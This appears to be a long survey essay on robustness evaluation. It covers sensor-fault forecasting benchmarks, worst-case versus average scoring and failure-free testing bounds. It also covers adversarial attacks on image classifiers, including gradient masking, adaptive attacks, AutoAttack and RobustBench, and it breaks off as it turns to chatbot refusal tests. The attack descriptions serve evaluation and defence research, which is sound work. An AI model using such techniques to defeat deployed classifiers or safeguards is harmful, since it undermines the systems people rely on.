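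*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) tests models that forecast quantities such as air pollution, a wind turbine's output and motorway traffic from the past 96 hours of readings. It reports each model's error without faults, its error under whichever of eight sensor faults raises it most, and the ratio of the two.

The model with the lowest error without faults often isn't the one with the lowest error under its worst fault. On the wind turbine data, ModernTCN had a slightly lower error than the recurrent network GRU when the sensors worked (0.336 against 0.346), but a higher one under its worst fault (0.397 against 0.368). On the traffic data, the large pretrained forecasting model Chronos-2 had a lower error without faults than the simple linear model DLinear (0.602 against 0.684). Under the worst fault, Chronos-2's error almost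 doubled to 1.150, while DLinear's rose to 0.806.

Windmann and colleagues reached largely the same conclusions about which training methods help against which faults when they compared the methods by their average result over faults instead of their result on the worst fault. For choosing among those methods, testing under faults at all mattered more than how the researchers combined the results.

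Even the worst-case score, which is computed on the worst kind of fault, averages over severities and many stretches of data, so a rare disaster within one kind of fault would barely affect it.

### The case for averages

A model's lowest measured accuracy across conditions tends to be too low by chance, as with the WILDS camera locations, and the error grows as conditions are added. If a model is 90% accurate in every condition and each has 400 test images, its lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 87.4% with 15 conditions and 86.2% with 100. Researchers can correct for this by using half the images to find the worst condition and the other half to measure accuracy in it.

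The minimum can also fall just because a benchmark grows, since a new condition can lower a model's minimum or leave it unchanged but never raise it. Someone who tests a model in 100 conditions will therefore tend to report a worse figure than someone who tests it in 15, which gives a company that wants to look good a reason to test less. Minimums are comparable only when everyone uses the same list of conditions. An average has a similar problem, since adding easy conditions improves it, but more testing doesn't raise or lower it predictably.

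Wrong labels can distort a minimum more than an average. Mislabelling 1% of a test set can change average accuracy by at most one percentage point. But if a group of 50 images has ten wrong labels, a perfect model will score 80% on it, and that may well be its lowest score on any group. A model that had learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes would rank higher. CVaR over individual examples has the same weakness, because the worst 1% of a very good model's results could consist entirely of mislabelled examples.

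Some of the instability in a worst-case score reflects real differences between trained models, not measurement noise. When Windmann and colleagues trained a transformer called PatchTST three times on air-pollution data with different random seeds, its error without faults hardly changed, at 0.338, 0.333 and 0.330. But its worst fault multiplied that error by 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35. They also examined 14 versions from the second run whose validation losses without faults were within 3% of the best. In ten, noise was the worst fault, and it raised the error by about a third on average. In the other four, brief spikes in the readings were the worst fault, and the error more than doubled. Those four all had the same network width and learning rate.

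So the unstable score reflected a real difference between models that looked interchangeable when tested without faults. In such a case, a developer should train the model several times and test each version, because the average without faults is steady and doesn't show the danger. For most of the other models, the ratio changed little from one seed to the next.

These objections are good reasons not to rank models by a raw minimum over small groups, but they don't justify publishing only the average, which leaves out results the researchers already have. A table of every condition, with sample sizes and a margin of error for the worst one, would let readers calculate whichever measure suits their purpose.

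### What a test without failures can prove

Even the result for the worst condition can look perfect if failures are rare. Suppose a model fails on a proportion *p* of inputs, independently each time. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance is only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

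After 3,000 tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. A single failure in *n* tests raises the bound from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. Retraining the model to fix that failure produces a different model, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

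Worst-case claims need even more data. To show that a model fails on fewer than one in 1,000 inputs in each of 15 conditions, with 95% confidence in all 15 claims together, a tester needs to run about 5,700 tests per condition, or about 86,000 in total, and see no failures.

Software engineers faced this problem before machine learning researchers did. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined it in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), when aircraft makers were starting to use computers for flight controls. The usual target for the most critical aircraft systems was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of 3/*n*, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to show that a system met this target, which would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the system or 340 years with 1,000 copies running at once.

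Littlewood and Strigini also considered what a successful test implies about the future. If every failure rate seems equally likely beforehand and a system has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only about a 0.1% chance of running another million. Anyone who is confident of a million hours after such a short test must have been nearly as confident before it. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as good engineering practice and models of a system's structure. They concluded that combining it with testing helps, but not enough to validate such extreme targets for complex software.

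The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the inputs the system will meet. Benchmarks often meet neither assumption. ImageNet-C's 3.75 million images are 75 altered versions of the same 50,000 photographs, and a model that recognises the object in one version is more likely to recognise it in the others. If a model classified every image correctly, treating the images as independent tests would put its failure rate below one in a million. Counting each photograph as one test raises the bound to about six in 100,000, and even that applies only to similar photographs with the same kinds of damage.

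## What did a standard adversarial leaderboard fix?

A test of adversarial robustness uses an attack to search for inputs that make a model fail, so the test is only as good as the attack. Until about 2020, researchers usually chose the attacks for testing their own defences, and nearly all the published figures that others rechecked were too high. RobustBench, a leaderboard launched in 2020, largely corrected this for the models it accepts. However, it excludes models that its standard attacks can't test reliably, which limits what its scores mean.

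### Why the published figures were too high

Accuracy under any particular attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack gives a figure far above the true value. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that ordinary test accuracy has no such bias. A defence can therefore get a high score either by removing adversarial examples or by making them hard to find. Uesato and colleagues call the second effect "obscurity".

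Most attacks on images search by using the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the step

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

where *L* is the loss, *η* is the step size and *P* moves the image back within the allowed limit. If the gradient is zero or misleading, the search gets nowhere, even when harmful changes exist. A defence that rounds pixel values before classifying them can have this effect, because a tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding.

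Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted by a leading conference that year. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker, and the team broke six completely and one partly. When a defence included a step with no usable gradient, they replaced that step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. When a defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. When a defence repeated a computation so often that the gradient vanished or exploded, they reformulated the attacker's search to avoid that computation.

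Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions with an attack that needs no gradient formula. It makes small random changes to an image and compares the model's outputs to estimate which changes push the model toward a wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, the attack cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence that tries to clean up altered images, from 75% to below 10%. It cut the accuracy of a defence for ImageNet from 75% to zero. Accuracy stayed close to the original 47% under adversarial training, in which a network trains on harmful changes found by an attack.

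Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed against the particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet they broke all 13 of the recent defences they chose to examine. They picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate for the whole field, but they did not drop any that proved difficult. Their attacks used only well-known techniques. A common mistake in the original evaluations was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one.

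### The DEEPSEC dispute

DEEPSEC, a platform that Ling and colleagues presented in 2019, was an early attempt to compare many attacks and defences under the same conditions. It created adversarial images against an undefended model, tested each defended model on the same images, and averaged the results over the attacks.

Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, argued that security must be measured by the worst case. He explained that a defence's average of 60% describes an attacker who first picks a threat model at random, with a 50% chance of a limit on the change to each pixel, 45% of a limit on the overall size of the change and 5% of a limit on how many pixels change. The attacker then picks at random one of the attacks that DEEPSEC tested under that threat model, and fails 60% of the time. No real attacker would choose attacks this way. On CIFAR-10, earlier attacks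 had also shown that the defence with the best average was weaker than the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues.

Reusing images made for an undefended model was a separate flaw. In *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), a discussion on the project's GitHub page, Carlini compared it to building a computer that stores the bytes of a number in a new order. All existing malware would fail on that computer, but only because nobody had yet rewritten the malware to run on it.

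Carlini also found errors in the experiments. One simple attack succeeded on 30.4% of images in DEEPSEC's version and on 66% in Carlini's own. Some tests let the attacker change pixels by half their full range, which is enough to turn any picture solid grey. In one result, an attacker did worse with a larger limit than with a smaller one, although the larger limit allows every change the smaller one does.

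The DEEPSEC team defended its use of averages in a second discussion, *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis* (2019). They agreed that security is a worst-case guarantee, but argued that practical security is often relative or "statistical". Their example was that people consider Windows 10 more secure than Windows XP, though neither is perfectly secure. Carlini replied that worst-case accuracy can also compare imperfect defences, since Madry and colleagues' model got about 45% right under attack and PixelDefend got 9%.

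On the reused images, the DEEPSEC team pointed out that their paper said near the start that its attackers were unaware of the defences. They added that nobody can prove an adaptive attack is the best one possible. Carlini wanted the abstract and conclusions to state the restriction to unaware attackers too, because a conference speaker had already quoted the paper as evidence that defences work against attackers with full access to the model.

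Carlini was right to object to the average. The Windows comparison could justify weighting each attack by how often real attackers use it, but DEEPSEC's weights depended only on which attacks it included. DEEPSEC correctly argued that no attack is provably the best, which is true of every later benchmark too. That is a reason to report the lowest accuracy any attack has achieved, because adding weaker attacks to an average makes the estimate worse.

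### Four attacks and no tuning

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, is a test that researchers can run without choosing any settings. It combines four attacks:

- **APGD with the usual loss** is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with large steps and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps increased the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far.
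- **APGD with a new loss** uses the same search and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer.
- **Square Attack** tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the model's output scores, so hiding the gradient does not stop it.

The new loss deals with overconfident models. If someone multiplies all of a model's class scores by a large number, its answers stay the same, but the gradient of the usual loss can become so small that a computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein's loss, in its basic form, is

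$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where *z<sub>i</sub>* is the score for class *i*, *y* is the correct class, and *z*<sub>π₁</sub> and *z*<sub>π₃</sub> are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same number changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so it has no effect. Against one defence, APGD with the usual loss lowered accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, but with the new loss it lowered accuracy to 41.2%.

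The four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the model still classified correctly under the earlier ones. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 for five defences. The average across the four attacks is calculated from Croce and Hein's figures.

| Defence | Originally reported | APGD, usual loss | APGD, new loss | FAB | Square | Average of the four | AutoAttack |
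|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Madry and colleagues) | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 46.7 | 44.0 |
| Feature scattering | 60.6 | 64.4 | 37.3 | 38.5 | 59.1 | 49.8 | 36.6 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7 | 71.4 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 66.9 | 53.7 | 36.5 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6 | 59.1 | 33.6 | 31.2 | 64.2 | 47.0 | 29.4 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 43.0 | 18.5 |

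Averaging results across attacks, as DEEPSEC did, would rank three of the newer defences above Madry and colleagues' adversarial training, but AutoAttack ranks adversarial training first by more than seven points. AutoAttack's figure for k-Winners-Take-All is lower than any single attack's because different attacks succeed on different images.

Croce and Hein tested 49 non-random models from recent papers. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight, but less than five points for most of the others. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, and the model's developers had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed much more computation. In nine further tests of randomised defences, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy every time, by more than 10 points in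 seven.

For a few models, researchers can also prove a lower bound on robust accuracy. For one network trained on handwritten digits to make such a proof possible, the bound was 93.32% and AutoAttack's estimate was 93.96%, so the estimate was at most 0.64 points too high. The error may be larger for models that nobody can verify this way.

Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a program that searches combinations of known techniques for an attack suited to each defence. On 10 of 24 defences, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the other 14 it did about as well or better.

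That weakens Tramèr and colleagues' claim that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", though the program only recombined known ideas. Language models may weaken the claim further. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether they can break published defences on their own when given each defence's code, a paper describing it and 1,000 images to attack.

Researchers have also begun to benchmark attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses AttackBench to choose reliable ones. AttackBench gives every attack the same computing budget and compares the changes each one finds with the smallest changes found by any of them. This can expose a weak attack, but there may be even smaller changes that none of the attacks found.

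### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench used AutoAttack to rank defences publicly. Each leaderboard fixes the dataset and the size of the allowed change, so a developer can't make a defence look better by choosing an easier limit. The main CIFAR-10 leaderboard lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. Another limits the overall size of the change to 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. For ImageNet, the limit per pixel value is 4/255 of its range.

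To enter, developers must have a public paper and share the trained model with the organisers, who run AutoAttack themselves. Croce and colleagues allow temporary entries without the model, but mark them as unverified and may remove them later.

The organisers added a warning flag after testing k-Winners-Take-All. Running Square Attack 30 times instead of once lowered its robust accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%. The leaderboard flags a result as potentially unreliable if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. Square Attack uses less information about a model than those attacks, so it should not normally find harmful changes that they miss.

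The leaderboard also has a column for the best-known robust accuracy, the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other valid attack, and ranks models by it. The column has mattered most when researchers added a new component to a model that was already robust. The table shows four examples from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking and another of its leaderboards.

| Added component | Original model, best known | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, best known |
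|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, first model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, second model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, other leaderboard | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases, the component seemed to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but a better attack brought the score below the original model's. If AutoAttack alone determined the CIFAR-10 ranking, the first MeanSparse model would top it, and the Stable Neural ODE model would be fifth instead of 16th. The warning flag appeared for the Stable Neural ODE model but for none of the MeanSparse entries. The attack that corrected the MeanSparse scores used the smooth approximation that Athalye and colleagues published in 2018.

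These corrections depend on someone attacking the model. An earlier project, RobustML, relied entirely on attacks that volunteers submitted, and Croce and colleagues note that it received too few. On RobustBench, most entries have the same figure in both columns. AutoAttack may have measured those models' robustness accurately, or nobody may have tried very hard to find a stronger attack.

The standard has lasted. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) calls testing with AutoAttack an "unwritten rule", and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the reference benchmark. But people can still publish bad tests outside the leaderboard. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a defence that a leading security conference accepted despite a bug in its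 evaluation code. Changing one line of that code reduced the model's accuracy to 0%.

### Models that the rules exclude

RobustBench accepts a model only if its gradients are generally not zero, it always gives the same output for the same input, and it does not run an optimisation loop while classifying. These rules closely match the three kinds of obstacle that Athalye and colleagues found in 2018.

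Croce and colleagues argue that such designs usually make a model harder to attack with standard methods without making it much more robust. Testing one properly requires an attack designed by hand, and according to RobustBench's website, such evaluations "cannot be standardized by definition". They preferred a reliable ranking to one open to every defence, admitted that this could bias the leaderboard, and promised to relax the rules if better standard tests appeared. Many earlier defences had looked robust only because they hindered standard attacks, so restricting entries was a sensible place to start.

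The drawback is that the leaderboard reports the worst result that known attacks can find, and only for models on which the standard attacks are likely to work. A model's absence from the ranking is therefore not evidence that it is weak.

The ban on randomness excludes some defences with mathematical guarantees, such as randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, the method can guarantee, with high statistical confidence, that no change below a certain size would alter the answer. According to RobustBench's project page, defences with such guarantees are an exception to the reasoning behind the ban.

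Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, give a further reason to avoid randomness. If a random model has a 95% chance of classifying an altered image correctly on each try, an attacker who submits that image 20 times has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>) of succeeding at least once. Resubmitting the image doesn't help against a model that always gives the same answer.

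They also removed the randomness from three defences by reusing the same noise for every input. With five or more noisy copies, randomised smoothing was about as robust with fixed noise as with random noise, and the robustness of a second defence hardly changed. This suggests developers could often make a random defence eligible for the leaderboard with little loss of robustness, though they might lose the guarantee that randomness helps to justify.

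The third defence, DiffPure, uses an image-generating model to remove noise. Its accuracy under attack was 88% in the original version and 67% with fixed noise, though alternating between just three fixed noise patterns brought it back to 88%. The 21-point difference could reflect real robustness, or the attack could simply be less effective when the noise changes. The experiment can't show which, because both figures are only upper bounds.

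### Averages on the same site

RobustBench's adversarial scores are averages over images. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied greatly by class, and that it dropped especially far for deer when the attack's limit applied to each pixel. Models with higher overall robust accuracy generally had smaller gaps between classes relative to their average, but some training methods widened the gaps.

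For common corruptions such as noise and fog, the site takes an unweighted average of a model's accuracy on each type and severity, including those in CIFAR-10-C. Croce and colleagues criticise DEEPSEC for averaging over attacks but accept an average here because nobody is choosing the corruption to cause a mistake.

That is a fair distinction, but the site could also report the worst corruption. The organisers' code repository already lists results for CIFAR-10 models by corruption and severity, so they could add a worst-corruption column for these models without running another test.

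## What does a rising adversarial robustness score measure?

A rising score on RobustBench's main leaderboard means that image classifiers are getting better at one fixed task, recognising small photographs after an attacker has slightly changed their pixel values. The best score rose from 44% for a method published in 2018 to 74% in 2024. Since 2021, most of the improvement has come from computer-generated training images and more computing power. It is much less clear that this progress makes any deployed system more secure, and a researcher who helped to define the task warned in 2018 that it was a toy problem.

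### Eight steps out of 255

Under the CIFAR-10 leaderboard's limit of 8/255, the attacker can raise or lower each of a photograph's 3,072 colour values, which run from 0 to 255, by up to 8. A value of 100 can therefore end up anywhere from 92 to 108. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rule for a change *δ* is

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.031$$

The left-hand side is the largest change to any single value. It is a norm, which is a measure of size. Researchers call the set of images within the limit a norm ball.

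The rule lets testers score a classifier on altered images without paying people to label every one, which is slow and expensive. If the changes are small enough, the tester can assume that the picture still shows the same thing and reuse the original label. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, explains that the limit should be as large as possible without changing the right answer, and calls it a common misconception that the purpose is to keep the changes invisible.

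This is also why he prefers to limit the largest change to any one pixel rather than the overall size of the change, the measure used by another RobustBench leaderboard. Leaving out the ones, the two closest images of different digits in a collection of handwritten digits were a 4 and a 9, with an overall difference of 2.83. Random noise that left a 4 readable had an overall size of 4.8, so a limit that allowed the noise would also let an attacker turn a 4 into a 9. When he measured the largest change to any one pixel instead, the noise came to 0.3, while the closest pair of different digits was 0.76 apart.

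Goodfellow calls the game "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning", after the fruit fly that geneticists study, and says it is "not a current, applied security problem". He had hoped that some simple method would win the game and also protect against changes that are harder to score. But the best results came from training directly on the game, and the resulting defences failed outside the norm ball. For example, the digit classifier of Madry and colleagues survived months of public attacks within its limit but broke when attackers measured the size of a change with a different norm.

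### The argument against the standard rules

A month later, Goodfellow and four co-authors criticised the way other researchers were using the game. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted more than fifty recent papers with roughly the same rules, many of which presented their defences as security research. Their argument runs as follows:

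1. A defence improves security only if it stops something that a real attacker would do.
2. Real attackers can rarely do no more than make tiny changes to an input that somebody hands them.
3. Even when attackers need to be subtle, the usual norms are a poor measure of subtlety.
4. Attackers can often succeed without altering anything, by submitting ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong.
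5. Many defences make a model worse on ordinary inputs, and so make that easier.

They conclude that, unless we know what attackers can do, a better score has "no clear relationship to security".

To support the second premise, they looked for a real product where an attacker would need an undetectable change, and found no compelling example. Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally can crop the picture or add a border, because the viewers won't mind. A spammer can design an image from scratch. Papers often mentioned an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash, but that attacker could knock the sign over without knowing any machine learning, and a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

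On the third premise, they point out that shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but usually counts as a large change under any of these norms.

They also attacked the digit classifier of Madry and colleagues, ignoring its limit. When they changed only background pixels, by as much as they liked, its accuracy fell to 0%, although the digits were still easy to read. They then drew a straight line at a random angle across each image. This needed no information about the model, and half the time it caused a mistake within about six tries.

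The fourth and fifth premises still apply to the best models. The top model on RobustBench gets 6.3% of unaltered photographs wrong, so someone who submits them at random will find a mistake after about 16 tries on average. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 99.5% accuracy for the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, so finding a mistake would take about 200 tries.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this last point, and the paper includes his view. He argued that the number of ordinary mistakes matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. A developer should therefore estimate how often attacks will happen. Suppose a share *q* of inputs are attacks within the limit, an ordinary model fails on all of them, and every mistake costs the same. If *a* is the ordinary model's accuracy on unaltered images, *a*′ the robust model's accuracy on them and *r*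 its robust accuracy, then the robust model makes fewer mistakes when

$$q > \frac{a - a'}{(a - a') + r}$$

When the alternative is a model with 99.5% ordinary accuracy, the threshold is about 22% for the 2018 method, which has 87.1% ordinary and 44.0% robust accuracy. It is about 7% for the current leader, which has 93.7% and 73.7%. Robust models are therefore worth using in more situations than before, at least against attackers who stay within the benchmark's rules.

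### Necessary but not sufficient

The usual reply to critics is that robustness to small changes is necessary for security, even if it is not sufficient. An attacker who is free to make large changes can also make small ones. If Δ is the set of changes within the norm ball and Δ′ is a larger set that includes it, then for any image *x* with correct label *y*

$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta'} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x+\delta) = y\big] \;\le\; \min_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x+\delta) = y\big]$$

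A model that fails inside the ball will also fail against an attacker with more freedom, provided that attacker knows as much about the model. A low score therefore proves that the model is weak, but a model with a high score may still fail against attacks outside the ball.

Gilmer and colleagues partly accept this. They write that errors found by a deliberate search "are still just errors and are worth removing if possible", and suggest presenting such work as a contribution to machine learning in general. RobustBench's listed reasons for continued interest in this kind of robustness also include security, but most are other benefits, such as models that are easier to interpret or to adapt to new tasks.

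The reply is correct, but it doesn't show that a higher score brings a model closer to being secure. Training for one necessary condition can make a model worse at another. Croce and colleagues give an example using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest artificial fog. An ordinary model got 74.4% of them right, while three models trained to resist small changes got between 22.0% and 38.8%. They add that such training helps on average across the suite's corruptions.

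A system can also be secure even if its classifier is not. Gilmer and colleagues mention that a phone with face recognition can check a depth map as well as a photograph, and that a voice assistant can notify its owner whenever it receives a command.

### From 44% to 74%

The table shows how the highest score on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has risen, using RobustBench's best-known figure for each model.

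| Published | Additional training images | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | Extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | Extra photographs | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.27% | 71.07% |
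| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the 2024 model trained on 6,000 times as many synthetic ones. The best score among entries that list no additional images of either kind is 58.09%. One of these entries reached 58.04% with the same network design as the 2018 method, so about 14 of the 30 points came from better training methods. The other 16 came with additional images, usually along with larger networks. The second 2023 entry used a redesigned network with the same number of synthetic images as the first, and scored only 0.4 points higher.

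Accuracy on unaltered photographs also rose, so researchers did not gain the extra robustness by sacrificing that accuracy. However, robust models are still considerably less accurate on these photographs than the best ordinary classifier. Bunzel found an average gap of 5.9 points for the ten most robust models and 12 points for all 98 robust models on the leaderboard.

The leaderboard has hardly changed since 2024. In April 2026 the top score was still 73.71%, and no entry was dated after 2024. Bunzel counted the same number of robust models in July. A record of the project's code repository shows only seven new issues and two proposed code changes in a year.

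In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, but their model does not appear on the leaderboard. Their first vision transformer scored 71.31%. They gained the other 3.7 points by using a larger one and training it for five times as many passes through the data.

### A predicted limit near 90%

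The team behind the 73.71% model also tried to work out how far this approach could go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, derived scaling laws for adversarial training, formulas that predict a network's performance from its size and the amount of training data. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters (the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns) on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted a formula for the loss, which in its simplest form is

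$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of images and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but *E* remains however much anyone spends. In the full version, *B* and *E* also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

The formula worked well within the range that Bartoldson and colleagues could test, correctly predicting the loss for two collections of synthetic images they had left out when fitting it. It also implied that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. The researchers trained a network less than a third of its size with about the same amount of computation, and it scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the previous record holder. They then used more computation to reach 73.71%.

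The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited and perfectly realistic synthetic images. The researchers estimate that this is also about human level. Reaching it would take roughly 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Their best model needed a little over 10<sup>21</sup>, about a billionth as many.

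These figures are good evidence that scaling up the methods of 2024 won't solve the problem, but poor evidence about what better methods could do. The prediction extends far beyond the experiments, which all used WideResNets, one family of networks, and similar training recipes. Wu and colleagues' result with a vision transformer suggests that other designs may do better. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress will require more efficient training and new architectures.

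### Pictures that no longer match their labels

A limit below 100% could mean the formula is wrong, or that some altered images have no right answer. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. Three team members and GPT-4 classified each altered image, and the three people then classified the originals.

On average, the people got about 64% of the altered images right. Assuming they would also have recognised all 7,371 images that the model got right, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because some of their mistakes had nothing to do with the attack. CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny, and people got some of the unaltered ones wrong too. The team reports that they did 25% worse on the altered images than on the originals, which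 means they got more than a tenth of the originals wrong.

The team counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose its original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. Some had become too ambiguous to recognise. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had made the image look like something else, and most raters gave the same wrong answer as the model.

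This undermines the reason for using a norm ball, that a small enough change lets the tester reuse the original label. At 8/255, the original label no longer fitted at least 7% of the test set. A model that answered as a person would on all 727 images would be marked wrong on each of them, so it could score at most about 92.7%. To score higher, it would have to give some labels that people would reject, for example "horse" for a picture in which they no longer see a horse.

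At present, though, invalid images explain only a small part of the gap between the best models and a perfect score. When the team removed them, their model's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, while estimated human accuracy rose to 96.46%. The model was still wrong on 1,902 images for which the raters could see the right answer.

The problem will probably grow as scores rise. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier research which found that altered images fool people more easily when the attacked network is robust. The problem is also hard to fix. AutoAttack changes images differently for each model, so a list of invalid images for one model may be wrong for the next. Removing the same 727 images for every model would favour the one whose mistakes produced the list. Checking each new model's images by hand would be fairer, but the rule was meant to avoid that work. A study with more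 raters, none of them from the team, would also give a more reliable count.

### Could a simple filter stop these attacks?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack's changes at 8/255 are unrealistically strong because a simple detector can find them. The detector uses a Fourier transform to measure how much coarse and fine pattern an image contains, then a standard classifier to decide whether the image was altered.

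Lorenz and colleagues attacked an ordinary, undefended CIFAR-10 network with AutoAttack and two older attacks, DeepFool and C&W. Each attack fooled the network on every image. The best image-only version of the detector caught all the images altered by AutoAttack, but missed 53% of those altered by DeepFool and 43% of those altered by C&W. Lorenz and colleagues worry that such a severe benchmark could discourage researchers from developing defences that would be useful in practice.

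They are right that AutoAttack does not imitate an attacker who tries to avoid detection. It is designed only to check whether any harmful change exists within the limit. The detector is also less practical than its perfect catch rate suggests. If the test contained equal numbers of altered and unaltered images, the published scores imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 8% of the unaltered ones. At that rate, nearly all the alarms would be false for a service that is rarely attacked.

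More importantly, an attacker can also target the detector. Gilmer and colleagues explain that detection is fairly easy when the attacker moves first, because the defender can collect the altered images and learn what they have in common. Lorenz and colleagues tested this easier case by training their detector on examples of each attack. It still missed about half of the images altered by DeepFool and C&W, although neither attack was targeting the detector. An attacker who moves second can look for a change that fools both the classifier and the detector, and Carlini and Wagner had broken many detectors this way by 2017.

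## Has the same pattern returned with language models and agents?

The same pattern has largely returned. Researchers have built corruption suites for models that answer questions about pictures and for agents that operate a computer, and most of the headline scores are again averages over a list of conditions. Tests of whether chatbots refuse harmful requests usually report an average too, and deciding what counts as a failure is a new difficulty. But some AI companies and a government institute now also report how often attackers succeed after many attempts, or how long an expert needs to succeed once.

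### Damaged pictures and written questions

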